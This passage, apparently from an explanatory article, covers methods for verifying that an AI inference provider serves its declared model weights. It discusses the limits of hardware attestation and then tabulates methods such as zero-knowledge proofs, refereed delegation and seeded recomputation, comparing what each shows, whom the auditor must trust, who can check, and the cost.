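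An attestation also doesn't show that the program works properly. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and kept the service from choosing the most likely tokens. A program with that bug would still have the expected hash, but recomputation with a correct reference program could expose the bug. Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a faulty sampler that ignored the model's scores for 1% of tokens, and the seeded comparison detected this in Llama 3.1 8B.

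### How the methods compare

The table applies to cases where the weights are public or the provider has published a commitment to the declared model. None of the methods covers requests that the provider handles outside the checked system.

| Method | What it shows about the model | Whom the auditor has to trust | Who can check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged two-server computation | the servers ran the agreed program on the shared weights; a separate check must tie these to the commitment | the servers not to collude, and any dealer | the key holder; anyone, in publicly auditable versions | an estimated 5,700 times an ordinary run for BERT-Base |
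| Refereed delegation | the answer came from the declared weights | at least one server to be honest | any referee with the servers' hashes | about four ordinary runs for an eight-billion-parameter model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | the answer came from the committed weights, in whole-number arithmetic | nobody, only the cryptography and its public parameters | anyone | 388 seconds per pass for Llama-2-7B |
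| Random paths through the computation | the provider probably didn't run a clearly different model | nobody, but a clever forgery may pass | whoever picks the path | milliseconds, and 3.4 megabytes per proof |
| Proved distance on audited requests | the provider's answers are as close to the committed model as honest rounding allows | Intel, in the prototype | the auditor | up to 1% of throughput, and 400 to 900 times an ordinary run per audit |
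| Recomputation from a shared seed | the tokens match the declared weights and settings, apart from rounding | the auditor's own copy of the model | anyone with the weights and the seed | less than one ordinary run |
| Client-checked multiplications | the server's products used the declared weights | nobody except whoever prepared the summary | the client | the client takes part in every answer |
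| Trusted hardware | the attested program loaded the committed weights | the manufacturer, and whoever guards the machine | anyone | under 3% to about 20% of throughput |
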